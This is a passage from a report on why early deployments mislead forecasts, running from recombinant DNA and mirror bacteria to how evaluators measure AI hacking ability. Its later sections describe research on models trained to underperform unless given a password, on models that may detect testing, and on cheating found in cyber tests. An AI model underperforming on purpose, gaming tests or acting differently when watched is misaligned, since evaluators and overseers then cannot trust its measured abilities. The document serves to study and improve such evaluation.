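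The public was largely absent too. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended, but most of the participants were molecular biologists deciding how to regulate their own work. The members of the Cambridge board learned enough to reach a moderate decision, which is a good answer to defenders of the scientists who might say that laypeople could not have rated the risks of different plasmids. The board's members also had the right to ask whether the work should take place in their city, which scientists at Asilomar could not decide for them.

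### The nanomachines that did not arrive

Unlike gene splicing, self-copying molecular machines did not exist when people began to fear them. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Drexler warned that runaway replicators might consume the living world, a scenario people came to call "grey goo".

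The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that somebody can build the first machine and that every copy finds enough energy and raw material. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines were impossible, because atoms would stick to the tools used to move them and there would be no room for those tools. Drexler replied that living cells already contain molecular machines, and in 2004 he argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators. Nobody has built a replicator. Nanotechnology has instead produced coatings, finer chips and tiny fat particles that carry vaccines, and regulators have had to deal with more ordinary questions, such as whether small particles are toxic to breathe. Forty years without a replicator is evidence against forecasts that one was close, though it doesn't prove that one is impossible.

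### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost only one form of each. Its DNA is right-handed, for instance, and its proteins are made of left-handed parts. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed.

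The danger arises because biological molecules recognise each other by shape. Immune systems might fail to respond properly to a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that kill ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. It might still find food, because some simple nutrients have no left- or right-handed form. If this is correct, such a bacterium could spread through people, crops and wild ecosystems with little to check it.

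Researchers in the field had changed their minds. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for work towards synthetic mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025), and some of the researchers who signed the warning had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. One of them, Kate Adamala, later said that virtually everyone interested in making such cells had agreed not to, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

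Mirror life still doesn't exist. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND in November, estimates that it could arrive in 10 to 30 years. Laboratories have made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, but nobody has built even an ordinary cell from scratch. Nobody has made a mirror ribosome either. A ribosome assembles a cell's proteins and itself contains more than 50 proteins. This forecast is easier to check than Drexler's because observers can see whether researchers complete these missing steps.

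Scientists disagree about how far this research should go. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that a speaker at a September 2025 workshop suggested the mirror ribosome as a possible red line, while others thought large technical barriers would remain even after one was built. Some participants also said significant evidence about the threat was lacking. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports proposals for a worldwide moratorium on research meant to advance mirror cells, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention, and legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may sell.

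David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that the danger is so great. He notes that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells because the drugs don't depend on handedness. Perrin may be right, but the case for a ban doesn't require certainty about catastrophe. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that works with mirror molecules, told BBC Science Focus that the molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria would be very dangerous and not very useful. A ban on mirror bacteria would sacrifice much less than giving up gene splicing in 1975, which would have meant losing bacterial insulin, as long as the ban left research on mirror drugs alone.

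It would also be risky to copy Asilomar's method of adjusting precautions after each round of experiments. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that such adaptive rules offer little protection against mirror life, because there are few reliable early warnings and even the first successful experiment might be impossible to contain. They want the United States to work with China and other scientific powers to prevent that experiment, and to commit publicly to not making mirror life even if it suspects that others are trying.

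Nobody can safely repeat the polyoma test with mirror bacteria, because researchers would have to make the bacteria before feeding them to mice. They can test the parts, however, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, is offering grants to study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work. The results could narrow Perrin's disagreement with the 2024 warning. Even a reassuring result would be weak grounds for making the organism, since an immune system that reacts to a single mirror molecule might still fail against a cell that keeps dividing.

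## Why first deployments carry so much weight, and where the cases differ

In most of the six cases, officials and the public expected too little of a technology, but they feared gene splicing too much. The table compares the six cases. Its last column gives the point from which the years are counted, because a different starting point can change the total by decades.

| Case | What people first saw | What grew | Who controlled the growth | What people could have known | Direction of the error | Time until the rules changed |
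|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location tracking (US) | A beeper on one journey | People tracked, precision, stored history | Phone companies, Google and police, none of them alone | That tracking might reach everybody, but hardly that people would carry the devices | Too low | 5 years from Google's warrant figures, 43 from *Knotts* |
| Live facial recognition (Britain) | Ten London trials | Faces scanned, accuracy | Police and the Home Office | That cameras could scan far more people | Too low on scale, too pessimistic about accuracy | No specific law nearly 7 years after permanent adoption |
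| Social media | Bulletin boards | Audience, ranking by predicted reactions | The platforms | That software would select material | Too low | Central rule unchanged after 30 years |
| Restricted AI releases | GPT-2's erratic text | General ability, including hacking | AI developers | That larger models would write better | Too high for GPT-2, too low for its successors | 8 weeks from the Mythos announcement to a voluntary US process |
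| EU AI Act | Software with one declared purpose | Range of tasks | Model developers and their customers | That GPT-3 already did many jobs | Too low | 4 years from the first draft to duties for models |
| Recombinant DNA | Imagined accidents | Routine use, evidence of safety | Scientists and the NIH, later companies | That K-12 survived badly in the gut (from 1975) | Too high | 2.5 years from the first US guidelines to their main relaxation |

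Rules changed fastest where one body could rewrite them alone. The NIH revised its own guidelines, and the White House needed only an executive order, whereas changing Section 230 takes an act of Congress. Six cases can't establish this as a general rule, and the cases also differed in urgency.

The column on what people could have known is the least reliable, because anyone who fills it in already knows the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told an ending rated it as more likely than the others did, and mostly didn't notice that knowing it had influenced them. The safest entries therefore rest on documents from the time, such as Knotts's argument about round-the-clock surveillance.

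### Judging by what comes to mind

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut that psychologists call availability. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe a demonstration in which volunteers heard a list of well-known men and women and then said which sex had more names on it. Each time, they wrongly chose the sex whose names were more famous.

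With a new technology, the pilot may be the only example anyone can recall. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) discusses a similar case from a 1962 study by Robert Kates. People living on flood plains tended to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the upper limit of the loss worth worrying about.

Slovic and colleagues also tested whether people notice what a description leaves out. They gave students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. Some students' diagrams left out the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief, but kept a category for all other problems. The share these students gave that category should have risen from 7.8 per cent of failures to 46.8 per cent, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. Anybody who saw a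 sample of Baltimore's aerial pictures, but not the contract's terms about number-plate readers, was in the same position as the students with the incomplete diagram.

Availability can also exaggerate a danger. Merely discussing an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine and so seem riskier, whatever the evidence shows. Slovic and colleagues use recombinant DNA as their example, and report that leading researchers soon regretted raising the alarm in public. People therefore give more weight to whatever is vivid, whether it is a harmless pilot or a frightening story.

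Anchoring is the habit of starting from a number and adjusting too little. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and asked them to estimate it. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who started from 10 and 45 per cent among those who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

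Someone who starts from a beeper and imagines something slightly better may be making the same mistake. But unlike the wheel's number, an early deployment is real evidence and a sensible place to start. The experiments also measured students' estimates, not the judgements of Justices or legislators who had months to think and lawyers to argue with them.

Another experiment that Tversky and Kahneman report helps explain why people can make both errors at once. Participants could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred this to betting on a single draw from a bag that was half red, although it gave them a 48 per cent chance of winning instead of 50. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 per cent red, which had a 52 per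 cent chance of winning.

A detailed forecast, such as Drexler's of runaway replicators, resembles the seven draws in a row, because every step has to happen. Function creep resembles the bet on at least one red marble. If a camera network could acquire any of seven new uses, each with an independent 10 per cent chance, it would more likely than not acquire at least one. People will tend to overestimate the chance that the detailed forecast comes true and underestimate the chance of some unspecified new use.

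Not all psychologists accept this gloomy view of human judgement. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, note that a 1967 review of more than 160 experiments likened the mind to an intuitive statistician. They argue that psychologists' view of human judgement later worsened partly because experimental methods changed. In many older experiments people learned from repeated experience, while in later ones they usually read a description and answered once. If that is right, people who get regular feedback about a technology may correct their first impressions quite well. But a resident of Vine Grove gets no feedback about who is searching the town's number-plate records.

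### Growth that looks like a straight line

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 a year, so the correct answer was roughly 22,000. In experiments of this kind, two-thirds of participants often gave less than a tenth of the correct figure, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

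Their answers fitted a simple formula, which *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a 1978 paper by Wagenaar and Han Timmers, restates. If a quantity really multiplies by *e*^*b* in each period, people continue the series as if it multiplied by:

*α × e^(βb)*

Here *α* is 1 or a little more, and *β* is usually below 0.2. For the pollution index, *b* is 1. With *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.2, people would expect growth of 22 per cent a year and an index of about 400 after five years, less than a fiftieth of the true value. As the paper's title indicates, showing people more points from the series did not improve their answers.

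The same bias appeared in estimates of real coronavirus cases. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* estimated the number of cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80 per cent of the participants who estimated case numbers expected others to guess too low, and then did so themselves, so knowing about the bias is not enough to avoid it. Describing the growth by its doubling time reduced the error.

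Expecting growth to slow isn't always a mistake, though, because most exponential growth does. Geofence warrants increased almost twelvefold between 2018 and 2020, to 11,554. At that pace, police would have obtained about 1.6 million in 2024, an implausible number for courts that approve warrants one at a time. In these experiments, the series was designed to keep growing exponentially, so a participant who sensibly expected a limit counted as biased. For a technology, it is useful to consider what would stop the growth, such as cost, limited staff, public opposition or a lack of further uses.

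### Familiarity and dread

Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk* mapped 81 hazards by how people rated their characteristics. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences. The first was dread, which was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The second was how unknown a hazard seemed, which was high for hazards that were new, invisible or slow to show their effects. The public's sense of risk and its wish for strict regulation rose mainly with dread, while experts' ratings followed expected deaths more closely.

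Genetic engineering scored high for being unknown. Invisible, self-copying organisms understandably worried people more in 1976 than friends' holiday pictures on social media did thirty years later, even though the organisms harmed nobody. A technology that spreads through small, voluntary, pleasant uses gives people little reason for dread, and by the time its effects are clear, it is already familiar.

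Slovic's map compares average ratings of different hazards, so it can't show that a person who gets used to one technology comes to think it safer.

### Does using a chatbot change what people think of AI?

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that people who formed their views of AI from old, free versions of ChatGPT and people who used the newest paid models for programming and research were talking past each other (The Decoder, *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*). In an example from Willison (2026), ChatGPT's voice mode answered April 2024 when asked how recent its knowledge was, even though it seems like it should be the cleverest version.

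Most Americans who use AI use free versions, according to Michigan Public (2026), and OpenAI at the time let free users send its default model ten messages every five hours before moving them to a weaker one. Whether this difference in access shapes what people believe is less clear, because Karpathy was generalising from posts he saw on social media.

Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan came closer to testing the mechanism in 2024. They collected nearly 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations about one question after seeing another answered correctly or incorrectly. People generalised as they would about a human, for whom success at a hard problem implies success at easy ones. Language models often don't follow that pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to trust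 it with. People therefore infer general ability from a few examples, and with AI they can overestimate or underestimate it.

Surveys find that users think better of AI than non-users do. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most non-users had negative opinions of the technology's abilities and impact, while users overwhelmingly had positive ones. Non-users made up only 6.5 per cent of that sample, however. *LLMs for health* (2026) found that people who had used chatbots saw greater benefits in using them for health questions than people who had only heard of them. Neither result shows that use changed people's opinions, since people who expect little from a chatbot have less reason to try one.

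About half of American adults now use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), but many remain uneasy about AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI Topline* (2026) reports that 63 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. It also reports that 31 per cent expect AI to affect them personally for the worse over the next 20 years, while 23 per cent expect it to affect them for the better.

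People may also change their opinion of a single answer without changing their opinion of the technology. *Safety Nudges* (2026) studied 45 people who used a tool that prompted them about risks while they used a chatbot. Afterwards, they considered the chatbot's answers less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots barely changed. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change in trust.

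AI experts' beliefs also vary with how familiar they are with safety research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts whether people could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI on work that people can't easily check), 15 per cent agreed, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it. Learning about the subject may have changed experts' minds, or experts who were already worried may have read more about it.

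Beliefs about risk matter for policy. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between hypothetical sets of AI rules. Respondents preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, especially if they saw AI as risky or unpredictable. Lundgren and Tallberg expect these preferences to evolve as people encounter AI's effects, but a single survey can't test that. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) draws on surveys from April, August and November 2025, which can track opinion over time but can't by themselves separate the effect of using AI from the effect of the news.

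None of these studies randomly assigned people to an older or a newer model and then asked both groups what AI could do, so Karpathy's explanation is plausible but untested.

### Why institutions rely on the early version

Courts, regulators and legislatures would rely heavily on early versions of a technology even if everyone in them were an excellent forecaster. A court, for example, has to decide the dispute in front of it on evidence about what the parties did. This keeps judges from ruling on guesses, but it also means that lawyers can end up quoting a sentence from the first case for forty years, even if that case was about a crude device.

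Regulators usually need evidence of harm that will stand up in court. In 1978 the American workplace safety agency cut the permitted level of benzene, a known cause of leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1980 because the agency had not first shown that the existing level posed a significant risk. The agency brought the lower limit back in 1987, with better evidence. Requiring such evidence protects companies from expensive rules based on speculation, but it suits old hazards better than new ones, because a technology that has hardly spread cannot have injured many people.

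American state governments have tried to look ahead by setting up committees on AI. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed the 18 reports these committees had published. The reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks, and mostly treated each risk in isolation. Treating risks separately is a weakness if the danger comes from linking systems that are harmless on their own. However, Migineishvili and colleagues were comparing the reports with academic research, and they accept that neither the committees nor the researchers have an ideal view.

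Sellers choose a technology's first use and the words that describe it. A company that sells cameras to find stolen cars has picked a purpose that few people oppose. That choice isn't sinister, since a new company needs a customer with a clear problem, but councils and journalists then adopt the company's description. The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act went further by basing the duties that applied on the provider's own account of the purpose.

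Early rules also create groups that defend them. Economists and political scientists call this path dependence, meaning that early events limit later choices even after the original reasons have gone. A standard illustration uses an urn with one red ball and one black. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the share of red balls rises from a half to two-thirds. After a hundred draws, one more draw changes the share by at most about one percentage point. The share eventually settles, but nobody could have predicted its final value from the starting mix.

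The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that early choices are especially likely to last in politics, because laws are hard to repeal and people organise their lives and businesses around them. Section 230 fits his argument. Companies invested on the assumption that they were not liable for users' posts, and they now have the money and lawyers to protect that rule. When the law passed in 1996, no families were suing over endless scrolling, so none could lobby for a different rule.

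A rule's survival doesn't show that it was a mistake, and early rules don't always last. The NIH soon loosened its guidelines, partly because the scientists who had to follow them wanted it to. Path dependence is strongest when the people who benefit from the existing rule are organised and the people it harms are not.

### Pilots that persuade

Governments run pilots for other reasons besides finding out whether something works. Stefanie Ettelt, Nicholas Mays and Pauline Allen (2015) studied three large pilot programmes in English health and social care. They concluded that policymakers used the pilots mainly to promote policies they already favoured, and used the evaluations to convince critics.

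One of the programmes tested telehealth, in which patients with long-term illnesses take their own health readings at home and send them to nurses. Encouraging early results, including fewer deaths, came out in December 2011, and ministers soon began a campaign to extend the technology to three million people. The full economic evaluation, published in 2013, put the cost at about £92,000 for each additional year of good health, roughly three times what the health service normally considers good value.

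Officials can honestly run a pilot to persuade people or to work out how to introduce a policy, provided they are open about it. But the purpose affects the result, because officials who want a success will choose keen managers and provide extra staff, as police did in the early facial recognition trials, and the national version will have neither.

The economist John List has studied why promising programmes lose their benefits as they grow, a pattern he calls a voltage drop. In *The Voltage Effect* (2022) he gives several causes. The first result may have been luck. The pilot's participants may differ from later ones, or the pilot may have depended on unusually good staff. Growth can also have side effects and raise costs.

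Luck can greatly inflate the benefit measured in a small pilot. Suppose that a programme's true benefit is 2 points, and that the pilot is so small that its estimate has a standard error (its typical chance error) of 2 points as well. By the usual convention, only an estimate above 3.92 points counts as a significant benefit, so every pilot that passes this test will exaggerate the benefit by a factor of at least 1.96.

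Staff and organisation can matter just as much. In an experiment in Kenya, Tessa Bold and colleagues randomly assigned schools to get an extra teacher on a short contract, a policy that had done well in an earlier trial. Test scores rose where a charity ran the programme, but not where the government did. Similarly, engineers had predicted that smart thermostats would save energy. List and several co-authors tested them in more than a thousand Californian homes and found no significant saving, because people had overridden the efficient settings.

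A pilot can therefore exaggerate a technology's benefits as easily as it can hide its dangers. It may do both if careful staff and a short watchlist make the benefits look large and the errors look rare.

### How often do pilots mislead?

The six cases can't show how often first deployments mislead people, because this report includes them partly for what happened next. Five involve technologies that grew a great deal, and the recombinant DNA case is famous because of the alarm. If 100 out of 10,000 deployments had given people a badly wrong idea of what would follow, a writer could fill a long report with the six most striking. The same would be true if 5,000 had, so we can't tell from these examples whether the rate is 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

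The missing cases are mostly technologies that faded. In 2013 Google began selling Glass, spectacles with a small screen and a camera, to selected buyers for $1,500. Bars banned them, and commentators expected constant secret filming. Google stopped selling them to the public in January 2015, so for some years the pilot's poor reception was an accurate forecast. Other companies later revived smart glasses with much more success, so a judgment of the technology can depend heavily on the year it is made.

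An unbiased estimate would need a list of pilots drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos did something similar for nudges, small changes such as a clearer letter or a better-timed reminder. In trials published in academic journals, nudges had raised the share of people who did what was asked by an average of 8.7 percentage points. They then obtained the complete records of two American organisations that run such trials for governments. Across those 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. Much of the gap arose because journals favour striking results from small samples. Nobody has a comparable list for surveillance systems or AI products.

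### When a pilot is a good guide

A trial of brighter street lamps in ten streets is a fairly good guide to how they would work in a hundred. The lamps' function will not change, the people in the other streets are much the same, and connecting more lamps reveals nothing new about anyone. If the lamps prevent many accidents, ten streets may even be enough to show it. If a technology lacks one of these features, its pilot results need to be interpreted with more caution, though the pilot can still answer some questions.

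Recruiting early users who resemble later ones is the easiest of these to arrange, but organisers often fail to do it. People who volunteer for a new product tend to be keener and more skilled than those who get it later because an employer or school requires it. Including some reluctant users from the start would help.

A pilot of a linked system can measure the local effect correctly and still miss the main one. Vine Grove could count every stolen car its cameras found without learning what its records added to a national search. Before the trial begins, officials can at least ask which other databases the system could connect to and who could approve the connection.

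Small effects, such as that of Facebook's voting message, are hard to detect without a large sample. A finding of "no effect" means little unless the evaluators also state the smallest effect they could have detected. In the polyoma experiment, the NIH researchers chose a very infectious virus so that an effect would be easier to detect.

Ability is the hardest feature of an AI product to keep constant, because a supplier can replace the underlying model without changing the product's name. A government department that tests a chatbot for six months can learn whether its staff check the answers, whether customers complain and how much time the tool saves. If the supplier installs a much stronger model in the seventh month, the error rate measured during the test no longer applies, and staff who had good reason to check every answer may stop checking.

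## How evaluators can estimate abilities not yet in use

Anyone deciding whether to release, buy or regulate an AI model needs to know what it can do, which could mean any of four things:

- what people now do with it
- how it scores on a standard test, with fixed tasks, simple tools and a limit on computing
- how well it performs after serious elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training
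- what it or a near successor could do within the period the decision covers, such as a three-year contract.

A standard test can reveal far more of a model's ability than records of use do, and still miss much of it. Few customers ask a chatbot to break into a company's network, and safeguards stop many of those who do, so records of use would show almost no hacking ability even in a model that had plenty. A standard test sets the model hacking tasks, but it may stop the model before it has finished.

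Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it completes 80 per cent of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models managed tasks of about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. A supplier will probably replace the model several times during a three-year contract.

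Users sometimes discover abilities before testers do. Millions of them try things that no tester thought of, and some get more out of a model than its developer did. Test scores can also be too high. A model that finds the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look gets credit for a skill it may not have. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its tests of hacking ability.

### Better tools and further training

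In December 2023 Tom Davidson and three co-authors surveyed ways of improving a model after training, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The techniques included better prompts, access to a web browser, and software that breaks a job into steps. They compared the techniques by estimating how much more computing a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to more than five times as much training computing, and some to more than 20 times. Adapting a model typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as its original training.

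Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since built many of the techniques into their products. The figures came from other researchers' published results on different tasks, so multiplying them would not have given a valid total. Tools still help because a model with access to a computer can run its program, read the error message and try again, while one that can only write text has to guess whether the program works.

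Evaluators can also train a model further on the task they are worried about. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tested this method in 2024 by teaching models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples without the password often restored the full ability. The method was less reliable without good examples, which could be a problem once models are better at a task than the people testing them. A model may also underperform for other reasons, such as detecting that it is being tested.

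### A success rate of one in a thousand

A model that nearly always fails can still be useful to somebody who can afford to keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

If a model succeeds at a task in 0.1 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 9.5 per cent in 100 attempts and 99.995 per cent in 10,000. An evaluator who made 100 attempts would therefore see no success about nine times out of ten, and might report that the model cannot do the task.

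No successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million attempts without a success.

Many test reports use a related measure, pass@k, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. It is better than a single average for this purpose because different patterns of success can produce the same average. A model that averages 0.1 per cent over 1,000 tasks might have a small chance of solving each task, in which case more attempts will help a great deal, or it might always solve one task and never the other 999, in which case more attempts will not help at all.

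The calculation also assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt. That is easy for an attack on software, because the attacker can see whether the program crashes. A person with 10,000 recipes for a dangerous chemical, only one of them correct, would have to test them in a laboratory. Repeated attempts are less useful against a target that reacts, since the first few failures may alert its defenders.

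### Predicting rare answers from a small test

Public chatbots receive billions of requests, far more than any tester can make. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to predict from a small set of requests whether a much larger set will produce a harmful answer. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

An ordinary test records only whether each request produced the harmful answer. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability that it would, even when that was tiny. Requests differ enormously, and much of the risk comes from the few most effective ones. The more requests people make, the higher the probability for the riskiest of them, and it tends to rise in a regular way:

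*log(1/Q) = C × n^(−c)*

Here *Q* is the probability for the riskiest of *n* requests. The researchers estimated *C* and *c* from the ten riskiest requests in the small test.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in a million chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The probability has risen from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have about a one in 460 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. A test of 1,000 requests would probably have produced no harmful answer, but evaluators would have had good reason to expect one later.

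To check the method, the team had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of these requests and compared them with the true figures for 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Across all settings, forecasts were that close 72 per cent of the time.

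The average error was much larger, about fiftyfold, so the forecasts that missed must have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand on average. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. Only 34 per cent of these forecasts were too low, compared with 72 per cent of those from a simpler statistical method.

Even when a forecast is off by a factor of ten, it is often good enough for a developer to judge whether to expect a harmful answer in the first week or hardly ever. The method's main weakness is that it assumes later requests will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues studied only growth in the number of requests, but people trying to misuse a model will change their requests when the first ones fail. The team also did not check forecasts for billions of requests, because generating the true figures would have cost too much.

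### How much computing a test allows

Models can also use more computing on one long attempt, exploring the problem and correcting mistakes. AISI describes a model's ability as a curve of its score against the token limit. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

Recent measurements show large gains from more computing alone. Raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent. Around 8 per cent of AISI's hacking tasks could be solved only with ten million tokens or more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, had already concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

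A low token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task a person could finish in a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A test with a fixed limit therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first, and the evaluator may conclude that the model lacks an ability when it only ran out of tokens.

More computing does not improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit, perhaps because a model can't check medical advice by running it, as it can with code. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI abilities, suggests that a raw score is enough if extra spending hardly changes it, but that the measure has to account for spending where it brings high returns. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen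 and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and likewise warn that a low score may reflect the set-up of the test.

AISI still runs some tests with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. These scores are useful for following a trend, but they are a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could do.

### The simulated company networks

AISI's tests on simulated company networks combine several of these methods. A short hacking task tests one skill, but a real attacker has to get through many computers in turn. The Last Ones, a simulated small company network with weak defences, requires 32 steps from the first look around to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

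The AI Security Institute reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the network, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. No model has completed the network with a limit below 30 million tokens.

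AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI deliberately left a route for the model to find in earlier networks, but not in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover a weakness that the network's designers had missed.

The table lists the main results. Cooling Tower is a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The December results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

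| Reported in 2026 | Model | Network | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
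| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen before in its networks. Models can therefore now do part of the elicitation that evaluators used to do.

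AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results measure what the underlying models can do. Tests with safeguards on measure what an ordinary customer could get from the product, and the two results can differ as much as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do on hacking tasks. Anyone deciding whether to release a model publicly needs both, because the difference shows how much depends on the safeguards working.

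The task was also easier because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. Repeating the test without the error would show how much it mattered. Even so, 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence about this network under these conditions, since a model with a success rate below about 74 per cent would be unlikely to succeed in all 12.

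### From no successes to nothing but successes

The next models' results look like a sudden leap after GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, partly because only complete attacks count as successes. If an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends it, a model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time will complete about 3 per cent of its attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it will complete about 72 per cent. Real attacks are less rigid, because a model can often retry a step or go around it, but a modest gain in reliability can still turn a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds.

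Tests graded by difficulty show a more gradual change between the same two generations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on its own hacking challenges, which use real software and hardware. Success rates rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones, and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

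GPT-5.6 Sol had also nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Someone who knew only that it had failed every attempt at Zero Energy would have thought it much further from success than the other tests suggested. Evaluators can reduce this problem by reporting how far failed attempts got, as AISI did in April with its average of 22 steps.

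### What could an evaluator have forecast in April?

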